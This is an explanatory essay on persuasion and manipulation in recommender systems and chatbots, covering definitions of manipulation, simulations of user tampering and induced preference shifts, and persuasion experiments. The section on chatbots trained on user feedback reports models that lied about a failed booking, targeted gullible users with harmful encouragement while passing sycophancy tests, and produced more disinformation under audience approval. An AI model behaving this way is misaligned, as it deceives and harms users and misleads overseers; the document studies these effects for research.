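# Persuasive architectures in recommender and generative systems, and whether people can be made immune to them

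## What persuasive architecture means and what immunity to it would be

A persuasive architecture is an environment, such as a supermarket, in which people have arranged the selection, order, wording or timing of content to influence those who use it, or have set a computer to optimise the arrangement for that purpose. Public argument now centres on recommender systems and chatbots. Recommender systems choose and rank the items each person sees on services such as Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. Chatbots are programs that converse with people using large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge collections of writing to produce new text. Developers tune both on human responses, and some critics conclude that both will therefore come to influence people whether or not anyone intends it, and that the public needs some kind of immunity.

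In her TED talk *We're building a dystopia just to make people click on ads* (2017), the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci described how supermarkets put sweets and gum near the cashier at children's eye height, so that the children whine just as their parents are about to pay. She called this a "persuasion architecture" and pointed out that only so many things fit beside a till, every customer sees the same ones, and they work mostly on shoppers who have a small child with them. Software removes these limits, because a company can build a persuasion architecture for billions of people, fit it to each person's weaknesses and deliver it to a private screen, where nobody else sees the offer. Tufekci had made an earlier, academic case in *Engineering the public* (2014), about the combined use of computational modelling, behavioural science and real-time experiments in political campaigns.

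Her harder example is a machine-learning system that sells plane tickets to Las Vegas by studying past buyers and looking for similar people. Suppose it learns that people with bipolar disorder buy more readily when they are about to enter a manic phase, a time when many overspend and gamble. Nobody at the company chose this target or would know about it. The case is hypothetical, and her only support for it in the talk is an anecdote about a computer scientist who had detected oncoming mania from social media posts and felt unable to publish. She uses the example to make her main point, that the intentions of people in technology matter less than "the structures and business models they're building".

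### How a feed ranks and how a chatbot learns

Most large platforms rank posts in much the same way, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 guide by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Software first cuts the available posts down to a few hundred candidates. For each candidate it then estimates how likely this user is to like it, comment on it, share it or keep watching, mainly from how similar users responded to similar posts. It combines the estimates into one score, sorts by score and adjusts the result, for instance so that one prolific poster does not fill the screen. In its simplest form the score is a weighted sum:

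score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

Suppose engineers assign likes a weight of 1 and replies a weight of 10. A post with a 20% chance of a like and no chance of a reply scores 0.20. A post with a 5% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25, so it ranks above the first. If angry posts draw replies, they rank higher, even though no engineer wrote a rule about anger. The feed code that the social network X released in 2026 scores posts this way. X describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted responses, and PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* lists fifteen of them, including unwelcome ones such as blocking, muting and reporting.

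People choose the goal, and the software finds ways to reach it. According to Narayanan's guide for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the psychologists whom social media companies employ mainly influence the design of the apps. They have very little influence on the ranking, which searches for patterns in behaviour. His example is advertisements showing earwax or toenail fungus, which are probably not a deliberate attempt to disgust people. Clicks on advertisements are so rare that a picture counts as a success if one viewer in a thousand clicks on it out of morbid curiosity, and the software has no record of everyone else's disgust.

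Sources disagree about how narrow the goal is. Testimony from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2021) says that ranking at established platforms draws on many signals and typically does not aim only at short-run engagement. Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that companies tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because those are the forms of attention they can sell to advertisers. Both can be true, because a feed tuned to bring users back next month is aimed at more than short-run engagement.

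A chatbot's behaviour develops in stages. An LLM first learns to imitate a very large body of text, some of which, including some novels, contains skilled manipulation. Developers then refine the model for particular uses, which they call post-training. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge the model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those judgements. They then adjust the chatbot until its answers get high predicted ratings. Finally, the company that offers the chatbot usually writes standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's first message. These set its role, tone and forbidden subjects, and can also tell it to argue for something. So a chatbot may persuade because it imitates persuasive writing, because raters approved of persuasive answers, or because its instructions tell it to. Experiments that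 instruct a model to change people's minds study only the last of these causes.

### Persuasion and its neighbours

Persuasion, in the broad sense that suits most experiments, is changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication. Philosophers often reserve the word for cases that are open and well reasoned. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, use it only for giving people reasons or incentives that they can weigh for themselves. Coercion, on their account, removes every acceptable alternative. Someone with a gun to their head has no real choice but understands the situation completely. Deception plants false beliefs.

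The idea of nudging comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A nudge changes the "choice architecture", the way options are laid out, to shift behaviour predictably. It keeps every option open and leaves economic incentives roughly the same. Their best-known example is a cafeteria that puts the healthier food at eye height. Tufekci's example of sweets uses the same technique to encourage a less healthy choice.

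Manipulation is the contested term. In its loosest sense, it is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, often without their noticing. Susser and colleagues define it more narrowly as hidden influence, which the person is unaware of and could not easily become aware of. They support this definition with two cases about a woman who loves martinis but ought not to drink. In the first, friends who want company parade fine martinis in front of her. She gives in, but they have not manipulated her, because she knew what they were doing and could weigh it. In the second, different friends know that she worries about her weight, and they quietly post articles on the calories in alcohol where she will see them. She stays sober, which is the better result by her own standards, but they have still manipulated her.

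So only some nudges are manipulative. A nutrition label is not, because it works openly and helps people deliberate. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* calls the cafeteria's eye-level shelf "plausibly manipulative" because it works outside awareness and relies on a bias. The paper allows that a manipulative nudge may still be justified if something outweighs the harm to the person's autonomy.

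Sunstein has objected that "hidden" is too hard to define. Nobody knows everything that shapes their choices, and a government that prints graphic warnings on cigarette packets does not also explain the psychology that makes them effective. Susser and colleagues reply that people get by on reliable assumptions. A smoker can guess roughly why the picture is there. If the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print it so that smokers would turn to drink, that assumption would be wrong and the influence would be hidden. This answer works well for cigarette packets but less well for feeds, because most users presumably know that software ranks what they see, while few could say which of their responses it counts or how heavily. It is debatable whether that amounts to a reliable assumption.

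### A feed that nobody designed to mislead

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines when software's behaviour counts as manipulative. It identifies four criteria in earlier definitions and describes problems with each.

- **Incentives.** A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. It may still fail to act on the incentive, for want of data or capacity, and a system with no incentive could in principle manipulate by luck.
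- **Intent.** A system has intent, in their sense, if one can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about minds or moral status. No agreed way to measure it exists.
- **Covertness.** This is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Asking them is unreliable, because they may misunderstand the system and because the question itself invites a yes.
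- **Harm.** Someone has to say what the person would have been like otherwise. With a random feed? A chronological one? No platform at all? People change anyway, and often for the better.

Dropping criteria from the definition of manipulation does not help much. If all intentional influence counted, a tutoring program that chooses the order of mathematics exercises would be manipulative, because its whole purpose is to influence its students.

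The two accounts differ on a case that Carroll and colleagues describe. A video service optimises for engagement, and its system comes to steer viewers into long series, which they keep watching because they have already put in so many hours. No engineer planned this, and viewers haven't noticed it. Susser and colleagues would not count this as manipulation, because they think manipulation requires a manipulator who intends to hide the influence, and here there is none. For Carroll and colleagues it could still be manipulation, depending on whether the system steers viewers this way reliably, as part of a pattern that serves its objective, or did so only once while trying things out.

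The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because Susser and colleagues also define "manipulative practices" as strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. That definition could cover a company whose own analysts report the pattern and whose managers leave it running. Their account seems better for assigning blame, but the other is more useful for protecting viewers, because a viewer caught in the series is in the same position whatever the engineers intended.

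Definitions of "persuasion architecture" split the same way. The definition in *The Architecture of Algorithm-driven Persuasion* (2021) requires persuaders, meaning people who knowingly use the technology to change an audience's behaviour. This definition excludes architectures without persuaders, which are Tufekci's central worry.

### A weak claim and a strong one

"These systems are persuasive by construction" can mean two things. The weaker meaning is that their design influences people, which is hard to deny, since even a chronological feed has an order that somebody chose. Tufekci cites an experiment that Facebook ran on 61 million Americans during the 2010 midterm elections, in which a version of an election-day notice with small pictures of friends who had voted brought out an estimated 340,000 additional voters. This is strong evidence of influence, but not of manipulation arising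 by itself, because Facebook's staff designed the notice and chose to test it.

The strong form of the claim is that optimisation itself produces manipulation, even if nobody intends it. This also requires that training rewards influence over people, that the system finds a way to exert it, and that this way bypasses their judgement. Formal models of influence address the first two steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that the spread of angry posts and clickbait is consistent with systems having learned to exploit such content, and that platforms have had to demote it deliberately. They add that supply, demand and social networks probably also play a part. They conclude that nobody can rule out unintended manipulation, but this does not show that it happens. The evidence on AI-generated content was similarly inconclusive in 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report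 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the safety report found measurable changes of belief in experiments but little evidence of manipulation at scale, and warned that such manipulation is difficult to detect.

A company can grow very rich by influencing a few people in every thousand, so Tufekci offered her audience a false choice when she said that either Facebook is a "giant con" whose advertisements do not work, or its power of influence is of great concern. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute guide, users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and with little more than 5% even on TikTok. Narayanan's explanation is that people are just not that predictable, although the same systems are accurate in the aggregate. Susser and Grimaldi (2021), in *Measuring Automated Influence*, dismiss the image of "mind control" as a straw man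 from popular media. They add that the size of an effect does not settle its ethics, because a technique may do harm even where it fails to deliver what its makers promise.

### Two meanings of immunity

Calling people "structurally immunised" against such systems could mean that they carry the protection themselves, as vaccinated people do, in lasting knowledge, habits or motives that work even against techniques and topics they never practised on. Psychological inoculation aims at this by exposing people to a weakened and refuted example of a misleading technique. The phrase could also mean that people's surroundings protect them, as clean water protects people from cholera. This protection could come from what a platform optimises, its default settings, what a chatbot discloses or what the law forbids. Evidence for one kind of protection is not evidence for the other, because a lesson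 may improve pupils' judgement without changing any feed, and a change to a feed may protect users who learn nothing.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* defends the hidden-influence account, on which manipulation depends on going unnoticed, but denies that noticing an influence is enough to make a person immune to it. A person would need to know who is influencing them, by what strategy and why, and a notice short enough to read leaves most of that out. Awareness may also change what philosophers call the influence without changing its effect. The woman with the martinis, for example, drank even though she knew exactly what her friends were doing. Blanket resistance would not be worth having either, because someone whom no argument could move would be safe from manipulators but unable to learn from a doctor.

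### How studies report the size of an effect

Researchers measure influence in several units, and the same result can look large in one and trivial in another. Suppose people rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100. Those who talked to a persuasive chatbot average 54 and a comparison group averages 50, so the effect is 4 points. To compare it with results from other scales, researchers divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. If that is 25 points, the effect is 4 ÷ 25 = 0.16 standard deviations. Researchers may instead count supporters, meaning people who score above 50. If answers follow a bell curve, about 50% of the comparison group and 56% of the chatbot group are supporters, a difference of 6 percentage points. A press release could report that as a 12% increase in supporters, since 6 is 12% of 50.

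Relative figures mislead most when the starting point is low. In one advertising experiment that Susser and Grimaldi describe, advertisements matched to viewers' psychological traits were nearly 50% more effective than generic ones, but fewer than 1% of viewers bought anything. A rise from 4 buyers in 1,000 to 6 in 1,000 would fit that description. That gain of 0.2 percentage points would be too small to notice in any one person's life, but across the 3.5 million people the advertisements reached, it would come to 7,000 sales. Similarly, Facebook's 340,000 voters were about one for every 180 people in the experiment. Protection should also be judged in absolute terms. A lesson that cut the chatbot's effect from 4 points to 2 would have halved it, but the people who took the lesson would still have moved by 2 points on average.

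## Why a system trained on human responses can learn to influence people

The strong claim is that optimisation can produce manipulation nobody intends. This depends first on whether training rewards influence over people, and a simple calculation shows how it can.

### A user who changes

Suppose a feed shows one item at a time, and a user clicks on ordinary items with probability 0.5. One provocative item gets a click with probability only 0.4, but it agitates the user, who then clicks on everything after it with probability 0.9. A system that maximises the next click never shows this item, and over ten steps it gets 10 × 0.5 = 5.0 expected clicks. A system that maximises total clicks shows the provocative item first and gets 0.4 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.5.

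The theory treats the user as a *state*, made up of tastes, beliefs and moods that each recommendation may alter. A *policy* is a rule for choosing the next item based on what has happened so far, and the *horizon* is the number of steps over which the system adds up its reward. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for the policy with the highest total reward. Unless someone adds a term to the reward to separate the two cases, a click counts the same whether the system found something the user already liked or changed what the user likes.

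This example uses numbers that favour the provocative item. The item loses 0.1 of a click at first and gains 0.4 at every later step, so it yields more clicks overall from the second step onwards. If it raised later clicks only from 0.5 to 0.51, it would need at least twelve steps to come out ahead. It would also lose its advantage if it drove away more than about 43% of users for good. But it doesn't have to influence many people. If it leaves everyone else's later clicks unchanged, it still yields more clicks overall as long as it influences more than one user in 36.

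A longer horizon can also remove an incentive to mislead. Suppose a misleading headline earns a click with probability 0.6 but disappoints people, who then click on each later item with probability 0.3. A short-sighted system shows the headline, but one that counts clicks over ten steps does not, because showing it yields only 0.6 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.3 expected clicks. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) discusses this kind of clickbait and notes that avoiding it was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

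They also prove a result in the other direction, for a simplified setting in which a user has two possible sets of preferences and cannot change back after switching to the second. If the second set yields a higher average reward in the long run, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy causes the switch. In their example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him the first one scores −100 by his present preferences, but it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. The total turns positive at the third step, so a system that maximizes it over more than two steps will convert him.

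### Hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that training a system on the next click alone can fail to prevent this. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in its own future inputs. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better, or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. Such changes are not always bad. For example, a collision alarm alters its own data when drivers brake in time.

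Krueger and colleagues separate three questions that people often confuse. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise the learner's score. It is *revealed* if the learner would find the behaviour given enough training, and otherwise *hidden*. It is *pursued* if the learner behaves that way. They argue that changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even when the goal stays the same.

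One of their tests is a game in which a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating loses it half a point now and gains it a full point on the next turn. A learner that counts only the current turn should always defect, and ordinary learners did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still counted only the current turn, but those that happened to have been cooperating gained points from their earlier choices, so they scored well and got copied. In large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating.

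This matters for feeds because companies do something similar when they run several versions of their software for a month and keep the one with the most active users, even if each version predicts only the next click.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news site, where showing an article increases interest in its topic and uninterested readers gradually leave. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner and also changed readers' interests faster and more. The extra change appeared only among learners that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weak systems may not learn to exploit an incentive that stronger ones do. As a remedy, the researchers moved the learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own past influence. This mostly worked in the game but did not work well on the news site.

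Later work studies such loops under the name performative prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) sorts them into types and warns that their effects may appear only after a system has run for some time. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) is more hopeful, finding that a fairly small amount of real data can steady a language model repeatedly retrained on its predecessors' output. The equivalent for a feed would be users it has not shaped, and a platform would probably have to set some aside on purpose.

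### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study the kind of reinforcement learning that now interests platforms, which Krueger and colleagues did not use. They describe the problem as a causal chain: a recommendation changes the user's opinions, the opinions change later clicks, and the clicks are the reward. Tampering is *learnable* if such a chain exists and using it raises the reward. A system *exploits* it if its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations could not change anybody's preferences. Unlike several of the definitions of manipulation in the previous section, this one needs no account of intent, which is an advantage. In practice, though, nobody can run that alternative training with real users.

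In a simulation, recommender systems can learn to influence users. The simulated recommender offers a user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five simulated users range from strongly left to strongly right. The strongly left-wing user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Users who see articles from the opposing side become more attached to their own side. The researchers based this rule on field studies of polarisation but simplified it greatly.

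The recommender learned a strategy with three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session with a left-wing user, it offered mostly centrist and left-wing articles, and the responses revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it offered mostly right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked on but which hardened their views. In the second half it offered left-wing articles, which the user clicked on. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it behaved the same way with users it had not encountered in training. It just recommended centrist articles to the centrist user, whose views it could not usefully shift.

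A much cruder policy, which recommended the first ten articles at random and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned a similar number of clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because retraining kept arriving at the polarising strategy even though a largely harmless one was nearly as good. It also means that a platform in this simulation could give up tampering and lose hardly any clicks. The researchers deliberately used a simple learning method that provably converges on the best policy, so their result shows which policy is best under rules they wrote themselves. The neural-network versions that companies use have no such guarantee and might never find that policy.

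One possible remedy is to score recommendations by a fixed model of what the user originally wanted, and ignore how they respond now. But if someone became interested in politics on their own, their feed would never reflect that interest.

### Whose preferences should count

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to measure how a recommender would shift users' preferences before anyone deployed it. They trained a model on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen, then used it to forecast how preferences would change under a new recommender. The simulation represents preferences as directions on a circle. Users choose more consistently in two regions of the circle, which makes them easier to serve there and creates an incentive for a recommender to push them into those regions.

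The researchers compared a recommender that optimises the next step with one that optimises the whole sequence of steps. They then added a penalised version, whose score also depended on how well its recommendations suited the preferences users began with and those they would have developed with a random feed, which the paper calls "natural preference shifts".

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by "natural" preferences |
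|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Whole sequence | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Whole sequence, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender with the long horizon easily scored highest on engagement, which rates items by users' preferences at the time. But its recommendations had slightly negative value when rated by the same users' initial preferences. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement. Carroll and colleagues call the reduction slight, but it was about 30%, and it left the penalised recommender with less engagement than even the short-sighted one. A company that sells attention might not accept that loss.

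The forecasting model ranked the unpenalised and penalised recommenders correctly, but it overestimated the value of the unpenalised one as judged by users' initial preferences, putting it at 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08. With real people, such an estimate can't be checked against a true figure, because nobody can observe preferences directly.

Choosing the baseline is even harder. If the baseline is a person's initial preferences, every change counts as damage, even a teenager discovering jazz. A random feed is a stand-in for a person who could survey everything on offer and decide freely what to become, but it is not a very good one because a random feed also influences people. The researchers acknowledge that their penalty will sometimes fall on harmless changes.

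In their later paper, Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count, and find fault with all of them. Consider Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and some time later asks it for a burger. If the assistant must follow her initial preferences, she can never legitimately change her mind. Following initial preferences doesn't prevent influence either. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it, and an assistant that followed his first wish would push him into it. If final preferences count instead, a system that completely succeeds in manipulating someone gets the highest possible score. The most cautious answer permits only policies that every possible version of the person would rate at least as highly as having no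 system at all. In several of the paper's examples, the only policy that meets this standard is to do nothing.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that this caution becomes trivial, since influence on preferences is unavoidable and often welcome. They propose to let a system pursue a person's well-being under three conditions. The system may change the person's preferences and beliefs only by a limited amount, it may not create too much conflict between their short-term wants and longer-term values, and the person must endorse the outcome when looking back. The last condition has the same weakness that the earlier paper found in final preferences, because a manipulated person may endorse the result. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the limit on how much a system may change someone, which somebody still has to set.

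All these proposals also need a way to learn what people prefer, and clicks are a poor guide. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that recommenders rely on behaviour that only loosely reflects what users want to want. It cites an experiment on digital addiction in which 78% of participants set binding limits on their own use and kept them through the final weeks, even without an incentive. A recommender would have inferred from their earlier behaviour that they wanted more.

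### Chatbots trained to please their users

The argument about unintended influence concerns chatbots trained only to get good ratings, not those deliberately trained to persuade. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this argument with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played its users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers adjusted the model towards replies that these users had liked and away from those they had disliked, then repeated the cycle with the updated model.

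Within a few rounds of training, the system was behaving badly in all four test settings. When a hidden error stopped it from booking a ticket, it learned to tell the user that the booking had gone through. As a therapy chatbot, it encouraged users who wanted approval for drug use or theft. It agreed with users' political views, however extreme. When users were wondering whether to try something harmful, it told them less about the dangers.

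The researchers then changed most of the therapy users so that they did not reward harmful encouragement. Only 2% remained "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions, encouraged their worst ideas and gave everyone else proper advice. The result held even when the descriptions did not call these users gullible. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) showed no difference from the original model.

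Two remedies had limited success. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to stop the behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying, but it learned instead to talk users out of the trip, which is harder to detect.

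These conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the result did not require a long horizon. When a rating follows each reply, a model can be rewarded immediately for saying what a user wants to hear. This danger differs somewhat from the one in the click example. When the therapy user who wanted approval for theft got it, the model was exploiting a wish the user already had. The case of users who were unsure whether to try something harmful is closer to the click example. The model's advice led them to try it, they enjoyed the experience, and they rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues concede that this last setting is unrealistic.

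In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models on the responses of a simulated audience instead of a single user. Two small models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Simulated customers, voters and readers chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers trained the models on the winners. A larger model then checked the messages for problems such as false product claims and disinformation. In 18 of 20 comparisons, the problem became more common after training. The share of one model's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, an increase of 188.6%. With the same training method, the other model's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

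El and Zou attribute the deception to competition for approval, but their own figures do not always fit that explanation. One model's sales rose by at most about half a percentage point after training, yet its false product claims rose by around 40% to 57%. Some of that increase may be a side effect of retraining that had little to do with what the audience rewarded. In the one check with people, participants preferred the trained model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. This shows that a model trained on simulated customers can learn to appeal to real people, but it does not show that those people were rewarding deception.

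*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained versions of its chatbot on heart-shaped "Love" reactions, partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to use the chatbot in the following week. As in RLHF, the reward came from a second model, which in this case predicted hearts. The researchers also added rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live trial with at least a million prompts for each version, the version with the strongest Love reward received 28% more hearts. About one message in a thousand receives a heart, so this is roughly three more hearts for every 10,000 messages.

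The chatbot's tone became more positive and bubbly. Under heavier optimisation, it began ending conversations with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!", which attracted hearts without helping anyone. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and the model that predicted hearts sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom respond to a refusal with a heart. Optimising on users' reactions therefore changes how a deployed chatbot treats people, and in this case the developers had to restrain the change. The trial did not measure whether users' beliefs or wishes changed.

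### What has to be true outside the simulations

Training can produce influence in a real product only if something rewards the system for later effects, or for approval it can win by improper means. Not every system meets this condition. *Scaling Recommender Transformers to One Billion Parameters* (2025) describes a large recommender that learns entirely from past records, without live reinforcement learning. However, it is partly trained to imitate earlier recommenders, so it could inherit behaviours that selection had favoured in them. A longer horizon also does not automatically increase harm in practice. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase, which they attributed to unstable training.

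It must also be possible to influence the users. The simulated users could be influenced because the researchers designed them that way, but even people who are not very gullible may be susceptible. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who starts undecided between two hypotheses and updates by the rules of probability without error. The user's only mistake is not knowing that the chatbot is sycophantic. Across 10,000 simulated conversations of 100 rounds at each setting, the user became extremely confident in a falsehood more often when the chatbot was more sycophantic.

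Users might instead learn to steer the system, for instance by refusing to click on things they will regret. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) analyses people whose impulses conflict with their considered interests and who use an algorithm that maximises engagement. They can align the algorithm with those interests, but only if they plan far enough ahead.

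Finally, a way of influencing people must be easy for the system to discover and use. The simulations make discovery easy by limiting the options. Kasirzadeh and Evans gave their recommender three sources to choose from, and Carroll and colleagues gave theirs six kinds of list. A real feed chooses among an enormous number of items, each with a tiny later effect. Suppose an item raises a user's later click rate from 1% to 1.01%. To detect that reliably, a company would need to compare roughly 15 million later recommendations to people who saw the item with as many to people who did not. A large platform has that much data across all its users, but not for each one, so it could more easily learn a crude trick that works slightly on many people than a strategy fitted to one person's weaknesses.

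The simulations therefore establish that an incentive can exist and that a learner can find it, but not how large the effect is in deployed products. Carroll and colleagues said in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice, and that they had chosen their setup so that the recommender would act on its incentive. In that setup, the long horizon raised engagement by 31%. Figures from live products are much smaller; according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), changes to YouTube's reinforcement-learning recommender moved watch time by less than 1% in live tests. Those tests compared single components with a system that was itself changing, and they measured how long people watched, which can stay almost the same while their preferences change a good deal.

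## What experiments with assigned AI conversations show

Researchers assign participants to talk with a chatbot that has instructions to change their minds. They measure how far it can move people's views and test what makes it more persuasive.

In the standard design, participants first rate their agreement with a statement, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns them to talk with the persuasive chatbot or to join a control group, which has no conversation or chats about something unrelated. Everyone rates the statement again, and the researchers compare the two groups' second ratings. They need the control group because people often answer the same question differently the second time, even when nobody has tried to persuade them. If both groups start at an average of 40, and the chatbot group ends at 52 and the control group at 41, the chatbot's effect is 11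 points.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran three experiments of this kind with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants needed to complete only two exchanges to be paid, but the persuasive conversations averaged seven exchanges and about nine minutes. The average effect across all versions tested was 9.4 points. The researchers also varied the model, its training and its instructions to see what increased the effect.

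| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message from it | 3.6 |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness, freely downloadable models | 2.3 |
| The same method, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instructions to give facts and evidence, instead of just "be persuasive" | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
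| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |
| Training the model to imitate successful conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |

Larger models were more persuasive, but post-training, the work developers do on a model after its initial training, could matter more than size. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, of the same size but with different post-training, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, compared with an estimated gain of 3.2 points from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

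In a preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues describe training a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would shift someone's view. The model resembles the reward models that developers use to make chatbots agreeable, except that it predicts changes of opinion instead of approval. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This was their most successful training method, and it raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the GPT-4o of August 2024. Models of that size can run on a laptop, so safeguards at the large AI companies would not stop a determined campaigner. Commercial models gained less from the method, perhaps because their drafts were too alike for choosing between them to matter much.

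Imitating good conversations did almost nothing in this study, but it helped in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a small Llama model in three stages. It first learned to imitate conspiracy websites, which stopped it from refusing to write persuasive text, and then to imitate persuasive arguments. In the last stage, called preference optimisation, it learned from pairs of arguments to favour the one that had changed more minds. The researchers then had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. Some texts were written by the model at one of these stages, some were written by GPT-4, and some were neutral. Texts from the second stage changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than those from the first. The third stage added only 0.03, which could easily be chance.

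The two results conflict less than they seem. Hackenburg and colleagues started from models that could already shift opinions by about 7 points, whereas Dalmiere and colleagues' model had just been trained to write like a conspiracy website and had more room to improve. The third stage also reused data from the second, so there may have been little left to learn. Dalmiere and colleagues did not register their plan in advance. Their participants read fixed texts and could not reply, so the experiment provides little evidence about conversations.

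### Personalisation

Tufekci and other critics worry most about persuasion fitted to each person's weaknesses. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of tailoring a model's persuasion to the individual. They told the model what the participant thought and why, trained it on conversations labelled with participants' age, party and other details, and used the same details to choose between its replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point.

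Others have reported much larger benefits. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reported that personalised GPT-4 raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2%, a widely quoted figure that would turn an even chance into a 64% chance. But the figure compares a chatbot that had personal information with human persuaders who had none, so it mixes the benefit of the information with the difference between machine and human. Dalmiere and colleagues also gave GPT-4 personal information, and its texts moved readers no more than neutral ones did. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

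Personalisation can work only if different people respond to different arguments, and in these experiments they mostly seem to respond to the same ones. This is somewhat reassuring about political debate. It applies less to Tufekci's gambler, who was vulnerable at particular times, which a questionnaire about age and party would not reveal. A ranking system with years of behavioural data also has far more information about its users than these chatbots had.

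### More facts, fewer of them true

Hackenburg and colleagues gave their chatbots one of eight sets of instructions, several of them based on psychological theories of persuasion. Telling the chatbot to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to be persuasive. Two well-known techniques did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which puts a case in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judging and swaps personal experiences. The researchers point out that these techniques may work better when people use them than when chatbots do.

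The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions, and 75% among the commercial models. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign the number of claims directly, and instructions to give evidence probably change a conversation in other ways too.

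Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to give facts lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. Choosing the smaller models' replies for their predicted persuasiveness lowered their share by 2.2 percentage points. This is modest evidence for part of the strong claim about persuasive architecture, since the researchers rewarded only persuasion and the models made more false claims without being asked to.

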